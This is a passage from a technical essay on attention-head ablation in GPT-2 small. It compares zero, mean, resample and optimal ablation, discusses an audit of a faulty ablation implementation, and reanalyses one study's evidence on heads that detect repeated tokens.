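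In another respect, the test is too easy to pass. If we set a head's output to a large enough vector, later layers will almost certainly respond, whatever the head normally does. The interventions therefore have to use only outputs that the head produces, and they have to change the behaviour in question. For a supposed repeat detector, we could replace its output at a repeated "nurse" with the output it would have produced if "nurse" had not occurred before, and leave everything else unchanged. If no such replacement ever changed the behaviour, the objection would apply in full.

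Even that might not settle the question on Wright's account. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training and found that many of the eventual function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which later declined. They conjecture that induction helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism, which then partly replaces it. If so, a trained model could contain heads that training shaped for induction but that later layers no longer depend on for the tasks in question. Their attention pattern would have been selected for its effect, like the wings of a flightless bird whose ancestors could fly. Whether such a head has kept or lost its function is partly a choice of words, and that choice would not change the attention pattern or the ablation result.

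The objection is weakest where an ablation has a large effect. Removing L0H1 raises perplexity, so its output as a whole affects the model's predictions, although later layers may be using a part of it unrelated to repeats.

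## What an ablation measures

An ablation changes a head and records what happens to the model's output, so it can show that the output depends on the head. An attention map records only what the head does while the model runs undisturbed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review from January 2026, makes this difference the main argument for ablation. According to the review, Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention weights could produce the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith showed in the same year that removing the words with the most attention often changed little. These results count against treating attention maps as explanations, which researchers once did partly because models often attend to the words that a person would pick out.

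The reviewers correctly conclude that if removing a head makes performance worse, the head must have been contributing causally, but this does not show what the head contributed. Removing a head from a running model means replacing its output with something else, even if only zero. Every ablation therefore compares the head's output with a particular replacement, and the drop in performance can come from losing the output or from the replacement itself.

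### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two sources of damage from an ablation, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the head's output carried about the particular input. Spoofing is the harm the replacement does by conveying false information. The replacement may resemble the head's output for a different input, or it may be inconsistent with the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training.

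Suppose there are only two possible inputs, and the model uses a single head to tell them apart. It gives the right answer a probability of 99%. If the head's information were removed and later layers treated the two inputs as equally likely, the right answer would get 50%. If we instead insert the head's output for the other input, the right answer gets 1%. We can quantify the damage with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, here the new prediction from the original. It is 0.64 in the first case and 4.50 in the second, but only the first figure reflects the loss of information.

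The common ablations differ in what they insert:

| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output $h(x)$ | The comparison is with a model whose head |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | writes nothing |
| Mean | the average of $h$ over a reference set | always writes its average |
| Resample | $h(x')$ for a random other input | writes what it would for an unrelated input |
| Counterfactual | $h(x')$ for a matched input without the feature of interest | writes what it would if only that feature were missing |
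| Optimal | the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage | always writes the least harmful constant |

The names for types of ablation are not fully settled. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of whether circuits are necessary for and specific to their tasks, uses "resample ablation" for the version with matched inputs.

Li and Janson proposed the last method in the table. With $D$ for the inputs of the task, they search for

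$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\big\|\,M(x \mid h \leftarrow a)\big)$$

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, and resample ablation's damage is an average over many, so none of them can do better. Any damage beyond what the best constant causes must therefore come from spoofing.

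### A head that writes a constant

Suppose every text begins with the same start token and a head attends only to that token. The head writes the same vector on every input, so its output contains no information about the text. Suppose this vector adds 3 to the input of a neuron in a later MLP. The neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s + 3 - 4)$, where $s$ is a signal from other heads.

| Signal $s$ | Neuron, intact model | Neuron, zero ablation | Neuron, mean ablation |
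|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Zero ablation turns the neuron off over this whole range, so anything that depends on the neuron will fail. Mean ablation changes nothing, because the average of a constant is the same constant. If we deleted the head and raised the neuron's own constant from −4 to −1, the model would compute exactly the same function. Zero ablation could therefore rank this head among the most important in the model, although it gives later layers no information about the text.

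A real head's output usually has a constant part and a varying part. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when a language model is further trained to reason, writes this output as $h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is the average over a reference set and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Wang used mean ablation on GPT-2's induction heads so that losing the constant part wouldn't make them look more important than they are.

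Mean ablation has the opposite problem when the head never writes the average value. The next table gives the expected squared error in what a later component computes, for three hypothetical heads. In the second and third rows, +1 and −1 are equally common.

| The head writes | The later component uses | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 3 | the value | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
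| +1 or −1 | only the size | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 or −1 | the value | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, only the sign varies, and the later component ignores it. Mean ablation still does damage, because the average of +1 and −1 is 0 and the component has never received a 0. Only the head in the third row conveys something that the later component uses, and it is the only head for which optimal ablation measures any damage. Resample ablation measures twice as much damage for that head, because half of the random replacements have the wrong sign.

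Li and Janson point out that the mean is the best constant when the rest of the model responds linearly to the head and the loss is a squared error. The first and third rows meet these conditions, but taking the absolute value of a number is not linear. Later layers of a language model are generally far from linear, so the mean can also be a poor choice for a real head.

Zero ablation can also give later layers a strong false signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the replacements on a single scale. They paired true statements with false ones that differ only in the fact asserted. If a neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, setting the activation to $v$ corresponds to a dose of

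$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation as it was, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron the activation it has on the partner statement. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Setting the activation to 7, the average of the two, is a dose of 0 for both. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2.33 for the true statement and +2.33 for the false one. Later layers receive a stronger "false" signal than any false statement produces, so we expect the model to get worse at recognising true statements and, if anything, better at recognising false ones.

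One ablation also gives only one point on this scale, so we can't tell from it whether a later component switches on when the signal disappears or always responds in proportion to the signal. This distinction matters for explanations of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 81 later directions that the altered neurons could reach, 68 responded roughly linearly to the dose.

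### How much the choice changes the result

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in turn on the Mary-and-John task, and found that the replacement values accounted for most of the damage.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage (KL divergence) | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal damage as a share of this damage, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
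| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant does only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero. By Li and Janson's argument, the other 89% comes from the zero itself. The methods also rank components differently, and zero ablation's ranking agrees least with that of counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier methods when suitable pairs of sentences exist. Such pairs are easy to write when one word carries the relevant information, but much harder when, for example, one sentence has a "not" that the other lacks, because every later word shifts by one position.

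Optimal ablation can make a head look less important than it is, however, because the constant is fitted to the task. Every sentence in the Mary-and-John task repeats a name. Suppose a head writes 1 at a repeated name and 0 at a name that has not occurred before. It always writes 1 at the second "John", so the best constant there is 1. Replacing the head's output with that constant does not hurt performance, so the head appears unnecessary even though the task depends on detecting repeats.

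The same thing happens in mean ablation if the reference set contains only repeats. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over sentences with three different names, because averages over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name is duplicated. They also averaged separately within each sentence template to preserve the grammatical role of each position. For induction, Wang instead averaged over all positions to remove information about position.

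When sentences differ in length, only the longest reaches the last position, so averaging by position gives that sentence's own activation there. Li and Janson noticed this and pooled the later positions to prevent it.

The choice of replacement doesn't always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of removing from Llama-3.1-8B the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros lowered GSM8K performance by 40.6%, and replacing them with their averages lowered it by 36.3%, a difference within the variation between runs. Performance on general tasks dropped by 1.0% either way. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%. Since averages did nearly as much damage as zeros, the loss of the heads' average output can't explain most of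 the drop.

When mean ablation and zero ablation give different results, they may be measuring different things. *Thinking Sparks!* compared heads linked to reasoning with heads from the base model. In preliminary tests with mean ablation, removing either group lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so the paper used zero ablation to test what happens when a group is turned off completely. That test suits someone who wants to delete heads to save computation. But if two groups differ only under zero ablation, the difference may lie in the constants they write, so we couldn't attribute it to how they process the input.

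### One ablation removes every role

Ablating a head removes all of its attention units at once, whichever replacement we use. If the head has roles $u = 1, 2, \ldots$ whose effects roughly add up, the measured effect is

$$N(h) \approx \sum_u N(u)$$

where $N(u)$ is the drop in performance we'd see if we could remove only role $u$. Some of these terms can be negative. The table shows an imaginary head with three roles, and how the average loss on ordinary text would change without each of them.

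| Role | Share of tokens affected | Change in loss at those tokens | Change in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches repeated words | 10% | +0.30 | +0.030 |
| Matches brackets | 2% | +0.50 | +0.010 |
| Lowers the score of words already mentioned | 20% | −0.20 | −0.040 |
| Whole head | | | 0.000 |

Removing this head changes the predictions for up to 32% of tokens but leaves the average loss unchanged. On text with no brackets and few repeats, removing it would appear to improve the predictions. A large positive effect is just as ambiguous, because it could come from any of the head's roles or a combination of them.

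Some of this cancellation depends on the metric. Loss on the correct token can rise on some inputs and fall on others, so the changes can cancel in an average. The KL divergence from the model's original predictions is never negative, so effects on different inputs can't cancel. Li and Janson prefer it partly because a component may make the model worse at the task under study to improve it elsewhere. If we judged only by correct answers, we could drop such a component and wrongly take what remains for a complete account of the model. But KL divergence doesn't distinguish improvement from damage. It also can't reveal cancellation within a single prediction, for example when one role adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1.

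Most ablations also combine a head's effects across positions. Wang and colleagues included each head in their circuit only at the positions where it mattered, so their 26 heads make up only 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Ablating those heads at every position would have included the effects of whatever they do elsewhere in the sentence. GPT-2 also rescales the residual stream before each layer, so removing a large output changes the scale of everything else that later layers receive.

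### Huang's audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small

Even with a sensible replacement, an ablation can be implemented incorrectly. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found that an existing implementation removed something other than a head because of an error in the code. She then used the corrected code to test what single-head ablations show.

Her main task was copying. Each prompt had four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to predict the fourth. The comparison task was adding two numbers from 1 to 20. She used 200 examples of each task and ablated heads by setting them to zero.

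The error concerns where the code intervenes. GPT-2's attention layer joins the outputs of its twelve heads, $z_1$ to $z_{12}$, into one list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix. The result is

$$y = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^h z_h$$

To remove head $h$, we have to set $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication. The code that Huang audited instead set 64 entries of $y$ to zero, which doesn't remove a head, because every head contributes to every entry of $y$. This is an easy mistake to make because the layer returns $y$, which also has $12 \times 64 = 768$ entries.

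A layer with two heads, each outputting one number, shows the difference. Let $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1$, and let the output matrix give $y_1 = z_1 + 3z_2$ and $y_2 = 2z_1 - z_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads intact | 5 | 3 |
| First head removed ($z_1 = 0$) | 3 | −1 |
| Wrong method ($y_1 = 0$) | 0 | 3 |

The wrong method leaves part of the first head's output in place and removes part of the second's.

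On the copying task, the two methods' estimates of the 144 heads' effects were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.057$), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The two measurements for a head differed by 0.067 nats on average. This is only about a sixth of the effect of Huang's most important heads, although she describes the two as comparable. A fairer comparison is with removing an ordinary head, which has an effect of about 0.03 nats, so the error is larger than most of the effects the method is supposed to measure. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same family, the correlation was 0.001.

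Huang documents only one code base, so her result doesn't show how common the mistake is. Several other studies intervene in the right place. Wang replaces $z_h$, as do Li and Janson, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes replacing a head's slice with its average immediately before the output projection.

Accuracy can miss the effect of an ablation when the model's score is already 0% or close to 100%. GPT-2 small got 0% of the additions right, so an ablation couldn't lower that score. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, and an ablation could lower that score only by changing which word the model ranked first. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which averaged −0.83 nats for copying, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. A drop of 0.41 nats would take this to about 29%, but a word with that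 probability can still be the model's first choice, in which case accuracy doesn't change.

**Held-out data and control heads.** When heads are selected for their large measured effects, chance variation in the examples makes those effects look too large on the same data. Huang chose her top five heads using half of the copying examples and measured their effects on the other half. She compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads, and with 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer but none of the selected ones.

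| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to copying, selected heads | 0.412 (0.353 to 0.474) | 0.586 (0.511 to 0.661) |
| Damage to copying, random heads | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Damage to copying, random heads from the same layers | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Specificity, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Specificity, random heads | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |

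(All values are in nats. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the selected heads and the 5th to 95th percentiles for the random ones.)

Ablating the selected heads damaged copying more than ablating any of the random sets. The ranking of the 144 heads was almost the same in both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). This is good evidence that the effect isn't due to chance selection, but weaker evidence about copying in general, because both halves use the same template and word pool.

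The 0.412 nats is an average over five separate ablations. Huang never removed the five heads together, and this is also what made 1,000 control sets affordable, since she could assemble them from the 144 effects she had already measured. Researchers who remove heads jointly have to run the model again for every control set, so they use far fewer. Wang used five, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports three for one measure and sixteen for another. This limits what a comparison can show. If $k$ of $B$ control sets do at least as much damage as the selected heads, Huang's formula for the p-value is

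$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

Even when no control set matches the selected heads, $p$ can't fall below 0.25 with three sets, 0.17 with five or 0.06 with sixteen. With 1,000 sets it can reach 0.001, as it did here.

The evidence that the five heads matter particularly for copying is much weaker. Huang measured specificity as the damage to copying minus the damage to addition, which came to 0.139 nats (p = 0.078 compared with random heads). Ablating the five heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27 nats, two thirds of the damage to copying. In the one larger run that Huang had committed in advance to reporting, with 500 examples per task, specificity fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

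This doesn't prove that the heads have no specific role in copying. Random sets of heads vary widely in specificity, and some of this variation reflects real differences between heads, so adding more examples would only partly reduce it. The comparison task is also a problem because GPT-2 small can't add. When the ablation lowers the log-probability of the correct sum, it may only have made the model less certain that a number comes next. A comparison task that the model can do would be easier to interpret. In DistilGPT2, five other heads did show clear specificity ($p = 0.001$), so the method can detect specificity.

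### Huang's heads and the induction heads

In Wang's study, removing five heads together destroyed most of GPT-2 small's gain from repeated text. None of the five is on Huang's list, although we might expect induction heads to top it because they copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word.

| | Huang | Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Text | four words, then the first three again | 128 random tokens, then the same 128 again |
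| How the heads were chosen | damage when ablated | attention pattern |
| Ablation | zero, one head at a time | mean, five heads together |
| Measure | log-probability of the fourth word | drop in loss from the first block to the second |
| Heads | L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3, L11H0 | L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2, L7H10 |

The two results are compatible. Huang removed heads one at a time, which would miss induction heads that can stand in for one another. Four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, where many later components, including the induction heads, can read their output. Removing such a head would affect copying even if the head did no copying itself. We'd also expect it to affect addition, and it did.

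Wang's measure also filters out general damage, because an ablation that raises the loss equally on both blocks doesn't change the difference between the two losses. Huang's log-probability includes all such damage, and she needed the addition task to estimate it.

Zero ablation may have moved some of the early heads up the list because it removes the constants they write. Huang names mean ablation as a natural check but didn't run it. It would be quick, since her whole experiment on GPT-2 small took under four minutes on a computer without a graphics processor. Removing Wang's five heads together on Huang's prompts would test whether substitution explains their absence from the list.

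One of Huang's top five heads, L0H10, is known to be connected with repetition because it attends to earlier copies of names. Balogh's heads L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11 are not in the top five, even though every prompt repeats three words.

### What positive and null results establish

Neither kind of result identifies which of a head's roles is responsible. With that limit, and provided the code removed the intended head, a clear drop in performance establishes the following:

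- After zero ablation, the model needs something from the head on these inputs, which may be only a constant.
- After mean ablation, the model needs something other than the head's average output. This may be information about the input, or just a value within the head's usual range.
- After optimal ablation, no single constant that the search could find will do, so later layers use something in the output that varies with the input.
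- If the drop on held-out data is larger than for matched control heads, the head matters more for these inputs than a typical head does.
- If the drop is also reliably larger than on comparison tasks, part of the effect is specific to the task, relative to those comparisons.

A null result should come with a confidence interval, because "no effect" may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect one. It also leaves open whether other components covered for the head. If the interval is narrow and close to zero, it establishes the following:

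- After zero ablation, the rest of the model can do this task about as well without the head, so we could delete it for this purpose.
- After mean ablation, the model doesn't need the ways in which the head's output varies across the reference set. Features that every text in the set shares remain untested.
- After optimal ablation, the rest of the model can manage without any information that the head provides about differences between these inputs.
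- If the metric was accuracy, the ablation rarely changed whether the model's first choice was correct, though its confidence may have changed a great deal.
- If the metric was average loss, any improvements and any damage balanced out over these inputs.

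## The ablation results for the membership heads, re-examined

Balogh removed the candidate heads from GPT-2 small in two ways, which gave conflicting evidence about where the heads matter. Zero ablation hurt performance only on sentences that repeat a content word. Mean ablation hurt performance on both kinds of sentence, and slightly more on those without a repeat.

Balogh measured perplexity on 100 sentences of each kind. Mean ablation replaced each head's output with its average over 50 calibration sentences. The comparison groups were four induction heads and ten random selections of ordinary heads from the same layers as the candidates. The interaction in the table is the change with a repeat minus the change without one, in percentage points. Where Balogh gives 95% intervals, they are shown in brackets.

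| Ablation | Heads removed | Perplexity, with repeat | Perplexity, without repeat | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Candidate heads | +14.3% (10.4 to 18.5) | −0.3% (−3.4 to 3.1) | +14.6 |
| Zero | Four induction heads | +151.5% | +212.2% | −60.8 |
| Mean | Candidate heads | +9.3% (7.2 to 11.4) | +13.0% (10.2 to 16.1) | −3.7 |
| Mean | Four induction heads | +1.5% (−0.3 to 3.3) | −0.1% | +1.7 |
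| Mean | Ordinary heads, same layers | not given | not given | −0.5 ± 1.7 |
| Mean | L0H1 alone | +3.8% | +5.6% | −1.8 |
| Mean | L3H0 alone | −0.2% | −0.5% | +0.3 |

(The interactions for the two single heads are subtractions from Balogh's figures. Under zero ablation, the ordinary heads varied so much between selections, with a standard deviation of about 2,200%, that Balogh gives no average for them.)

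Balogh uses mean ablation as the primary method, following Wang and colleagues, and concludes that the heads matter slightly more for new words than for repeated ones. This difference is uncertain. Balogh gives no interval for the interaction of −3.7, but if the errors in the two columns were independent, the interval would run from about −7.3 to −0.1, and it could be narrower if the sentences are matched pairs. An interaction of −3.7 would be about two standard deviations below the average for the ordinary heads, but with only ten selections, the p-value formula that Huang uses can't go below 1/11, or about 0.09.

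We also can't tell whether the total damage is unusual, because for the ordinary heads Balogh reports only the interaction. A 13.0% rise in perplexity is 0.122 nats per token, or about 0.03 nats for each of the four heads. Huang found an effect of about that size for a random head in GPT-2 small, although on a different task and with zero ablation.

A software fault that Balogh found probably didn't affect these numbers. PyTorch's GPU backend for Apple computers can give wrong logits without warning. On the Mary-and-John task it reversed the preference between the names, giving a logit difference of −0.99 where the CPU gave +3.36. Perplexity depends on the logits, so Balogh reran the ablations on the CPU and reports the same pattern.

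### Why the two methods disagree

The induction heads show how misleading zero ablation can be. Setting their outputs to zero more than doubled perplexity, and the effect was larger without a repeat than with one. If the candidate heads' interaction of +14.6 showed that they specialise in repeats, the induction heads' −60.8 would show that they specialise in text without repeats, where induction has nothing to copy. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their averages had almost no effect. Later layers evidently depend on the constant part of these outputs, and the rest matters little in these short sentences.

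GPT-2 seems especially prone to this kind of disagreement. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured the correlation between the damage from zero ablation and from mean ablation of units that respond to grammar. It was lowest for GPT-2, at 0.541, and between 0.988 and 0.999 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral. In the models with high correlations, average activations are very close to zero, so replacing an activation with its mean is almost the same as replacing it with zero. GPT-2's averages are often far from zero. This may also be why *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found so little difference in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing five heads lowered arithmetic performance by 60.2% with zeros and by 55.4% with averages.

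### Balogh's inference, premise by premise

Balogh argues from the mean-ablation result roughly as follows:

1. The heads attend selectively to earlier copies of the current token.
2. Removing them makes predictions worse both in sentences that repeat a content word and in sentences that don't.
3. A head that only tested for repeats would not matter in sentences without them.
4. So the heads have further roles, as we'd expect if several computations share a head.

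Balogh doesn't state the third premise, but the argument needs it. Balogh words the conclusion cautiously, calling the result consistent with superposition and saying that a head "may" have several roles.

The attention data support the first premise for L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11. The second premise is true for only one of the two replacements. On sentences without a repeat, setting the heads' outputs to zero changed perplexity by −0.3%, with an interval that excludes any rise above 3.1%. Zero carries no information about the sentence, so by Li and Janson's argument nearly all of the 13.0% is spoofing, meaning that it comes from the averages Balogh inserted rather than from losing the heads' normal output.

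The weight each of the two methods deserves therefore depends on the result. A large effect of zero ablation is weak evidence, as the induction heads show. A zero ablation that does no harm is stronger evidence, but it could still mislead in two ways. Improvements at some tokens can offset damage at others when perplexity is measured. Zero might also happen to be the correct signal for a word that has not occurred before, in which case zero ablation leaves that signal in place.

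### A head that only reports repeats

A simple model shows why the third premise is false. The model and the comparison of explanations that follows it are a reanalysis of Balogh's published figures and don't appear in the paper.

Suppose a head is a pure membership tester. It writes 1 if the current token has occurred before and 0 if it is new, and does nothing else. If a share $p$ of the tokens in the calibration text are repeats, its average output is

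$$r = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p$$

Zero ablation changes the signal from 1 to 0 at a repeated token and leaves it unchanged at a new one. Mean ablation sets it to $p$ at every token. The table shows how much each ablation changes the signal.

| Current token | Normal signal | Displacement, zero ablation | Displacement, mean ablation | Mean ablation, $p = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 1 | 1 | $1-p$ | 0.8 |
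| New | 0 | 0 | $p$ | 0.2 |

Mean ablation therefore disturbs new tokens even though the head only detects repeats, because it replaces the signal that a token is new with a weak signal that it is a repeat. The model can use the original signal to improve its predictions. For example, a text often explains who a person is after naming them for the first time, and a model can predict this better if it has a reliable signal that the name is new.

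With $p = 0.2$, mean ablation moves a repeated token's signal four times as far as a new token's, but there are four times as many new tokens. Averaged over all the text, repeated and new tokens therefore each contribute $p(1-p) = 0.16$ to the displacement. The two contributions are equal for every $p$, because deviations above and below an average always balance. Mean ablation therefore always disturbs new tokens to some extent if the head's output differs between new and repeated tokens.

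Zero ablation hides this only because we chose to write "no" as 0. If the head writes $a$ at repeated tokens and $b$ at new ones, zero ablation displaces the signal by $|a|$ at repeated tokens and $|b|$ at new ones, while mean ablation displaces it by $(1-p)|a-b|$ and $p|a-b|$. A head that wrote 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no" would carry the same information, but zero ablation would change its signal only at new tokens. In the pure-signal model, the sign of the zero-ablation interaction depends on which answer the head writes closer to zero.

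The mean-ablation result also depends on the calibration text. If that text contains no repeats, $p = 0$ and mean ablation is the same as zero ablation. Wang and colleagues removed the repeated names from their reference sentences, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* likewise averages over altered inputs in its check on zero ablation. Balogh describes the calibration set only as 50 sentences, so we don't know its $p$.

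### What the pure-signal model leaves unexplained

Balogh measured whole sentences, so we have to add up the displacement over their tokens. "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine" has ten tokens. Two of them are repeats, the second "doctor" and the second lower-case "the". (GPT-2 treats "The" as a different token.) If we change the second "doctor" to "nurse", only "the" is a repeat. With $p = 0.2$, the totals are:

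| | Zero ablation, total displacement | Balogh's result | Mean ablation, total displacement | Balogh's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With repeated "doctor" | 2.0 | +14.3% | 3.2 | +9.3% |
| With "nurse" instead | 1.0 | −0.3% | 2.6 | +13.0% |

The pure-signal model explains why mean ablation harms the "nurse" sentence at all, and why the two kinds of sentence look more alike under mean than under zero ablation. But it doesn't explain why mean ablation does more harm without a repeat. If a share $q_1$ of the tokens are repeats in one sentence and $q_0$ in the other, the average displacement per token differs by

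$$(q_1 - q_0)(1 - 2p)$$

which is positive as long as fewer than half of the calibration tokens are repeats. The sentence with more repeats should suffer more.

Assuming that a false "yes" does more damage than a missed one doesn't explain the result. Eight of the ten tokens in the "doctor" sentence are new, compared with nine in the "nurse" sentence. If a false "yes" at nine new tokens raises perplexity by 13.0%, a false "yes" at eight should raise it by about 11.5%. The weakened signal at the repeated tokens should add about 80% of the damage that zero ablation did there. The total increase should then be about 24%, but Balogh measured 9.3%.

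The calculation assumes that damage grows in proportion to displacement. A later component might instead treat any signal above 0.1 as "yes". Zero ablation would then make every token look new, which is wrong only at repeats. Mean ablation, which sets the signal to 0.2, would make every token look repeated, which is wrong only at new tokens. The expected damage from mean ablation would be 13.0% for the "nurse" sentence and 11.5% for the "doctor" sentence. This result has the right sign, and the gap to 9.3% is within the uncertainty of the two measurements. The threshold hypothesis also fits the zero-ablation result if losing the signal at a repeated "the" does little damage.

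We chose this threshold after seeing the results, so the fit is not evidence that GPT-2 small has such a threshold. A real head also writes a vector, not a single number. But the example shows that the interaction can change sign even if the head only tests for repeats.

### Other explanations for the harm without repeats

The next table lists six explanations and, for each, an observation that would favour it. Only the last explanation is Balogh's, and several could be true together.

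| Explanation | An observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| "No-repeat" sentences still repeat function words | The damage disappears in sentences where no token of any kind repeats |
| Perplexity averages over whole sentences | Loss measured word by word shows the same damage in both versions up to the word that differs |
| The ablated set includes L3H0 | Removing only the other three heads does clearly less damage |
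| The heads copy the current token | Writing only the transformed current token in place of each head's output leaves predictions after new words unchanged |
| The average output is abnormal | Outputs taken from new words in other sentences do much less damage than the average |
| The heads also perform a second computation | Removing one identifiable part of a head's output harms sentences without repeats and leaves repeat detection intact |

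Balogh's "no-repeat" sentences exclude repeated nouns, verbs and adjectives, but words like "the" still recur. These repeats probably explain little of the damage. In the "nurse" sentence, the repeated "the" is the seventh token, so the heads' response to it can affect only the predictions of the last three words. A rise of 13.0% over nine predictions is 1.1 nats in total. If all of that were spread evenly over those three words, each would lose about 31% of its probability. Zero ablation also removes any response to the repeated "the", and it did no measurable harm.

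**Whole-sentence averages.** If Balogh used the matched sentences from the attention tests, much of the text in each pair is identical. In the example, the first seven tokens are the same and a position can't attend to later ones, so six of the nine predictions are the same in both versions, with or without ablation. Any damage to those six predictions raises perplexity in both columns of Balogh's table, so the 9.3% measured on sentences with repeats may have little to do with repeats. This makes it much less surprising that ablation raises perplexity on both kinds of sentence, although it doesn't explain what damages the predictions at new words. The whole interaction would also have to come from the last three words, which partly differ between the versions and may be harder or easier to predict for other reasons.

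Balogh describes the comparison with induction heads as having four heads on each side, so the ablated set appears to include L3H0, which Balogh had withdrawn as a membership tester. L3H0 can't be the main reason for the pattern, because ablating it alone had almost no effect and ablating L0H1 alone already does more damage without a repeat than with one. Including L3H0 in the joint ablation could still add to the total damage, since it might otherwise have made up for part of the loss from the other heads. When Wang and colleagues removed L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0 from their circuit for the Mary-and-John task, the logit difference between the names fell to 0.60, and putting back L3H0 alone raised it to 1.05.

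**Copying the current token.** If L0H1 and L0H5 write a version of the current token at every position, as the calculation for layer 0 allows, ablating them removes an output at new words too. The blog post *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* gives direct evidence that they do. It concludes from the heads' weights that both attend to all copies of the current token, including the current token itself. L0H1 favours nearby copies, while L0H5 spreads its attention almost evenly. The post describes the heads as acting effectively like a token embedding with some positional information.

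The post also traces one use of the positional part. A neuron in the first MLP becomes more active the further back the earlier copies are, but it tends to activate only at least 100 tokens into the text. It would not activate in a ten-token sentence, so at least this use of the repeat signal plays no part in Balogh's ablation. The author hasn't checked whether later layers use the neuron.

Copying fits the mean-ablation result well, since the average replaces the copy at every position, whether or not the token is new. It fits the zero-ablation result badly, because removing the copies should also have hurt sentences without repeats, and it didn't. The model may be able to do without the copy because the token's own vector is still in the residual stream. In that case, the damage under mean ablation must come from what the average adds.

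Across the two kinds of sentence together, mean ablation did more harm than zero ablation, raising the loss by about 0.105 nats per token compared with about 0.065. The average should be the least harmful constant replacement when damage grows with the square of the displacement in a head's output. Either later layers respond in a strongly non-linear way, or the calibration text differs from the test sentences in some way that matters.

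If a head copies tokens, replacing its output with an average could cause problems, because the average of many transformed token vectors is a blend that no single token would produce. Balogh doesn't say whether the averages are separate for each position. If they are not, the replacement gives every token the same position, somewhere in the middle of a sentence, and later heads that compare positions would receive wrong information at both new and repeated words. Replacing the output with zeros did no measurable harm in sentences without repeats, so some form of spoofing is the best supported of the six explanations, though we don't know which false signal is responsible.

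Balogh's explanation, that the heads also perform a second computation, is plausible in general, since most heads in GPT-2 small seem to perform more than one task. But a second computation that helps with sentences without repeats should also be lost when the heads write nothing. To reconcile this explanation with the −0.3%, we'd have to assume that other components made up for the loss or that an improvement elsewhere offset it. Both are possible, but the ablation provides no evidence for either.

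Evidence that many later computations depend on the heads wouldn't be enough either. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares the Mary-and-John task with one in which the model names the colour of an object from a list. Both tasks rely on heads that detect a repeated word, and many of these heads are the same. The repeat marks what to copy in the colour task and what to ignore in the Mary-and-John task, but this difference lies in the later heads that use the signal. A membership head could likewise matter for many kinds of text, including text without repeats, because different later components use the same "yes" or "no".

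## Experiments that separate the roles of one head

When Balogh ablated the candidate heads, everything they write changed at once. To find out which part of a head's output the model uses, we have to change one part and leave the rest alone. The formula for the output, with $M$ for the OV circuit, shows where we can do this:

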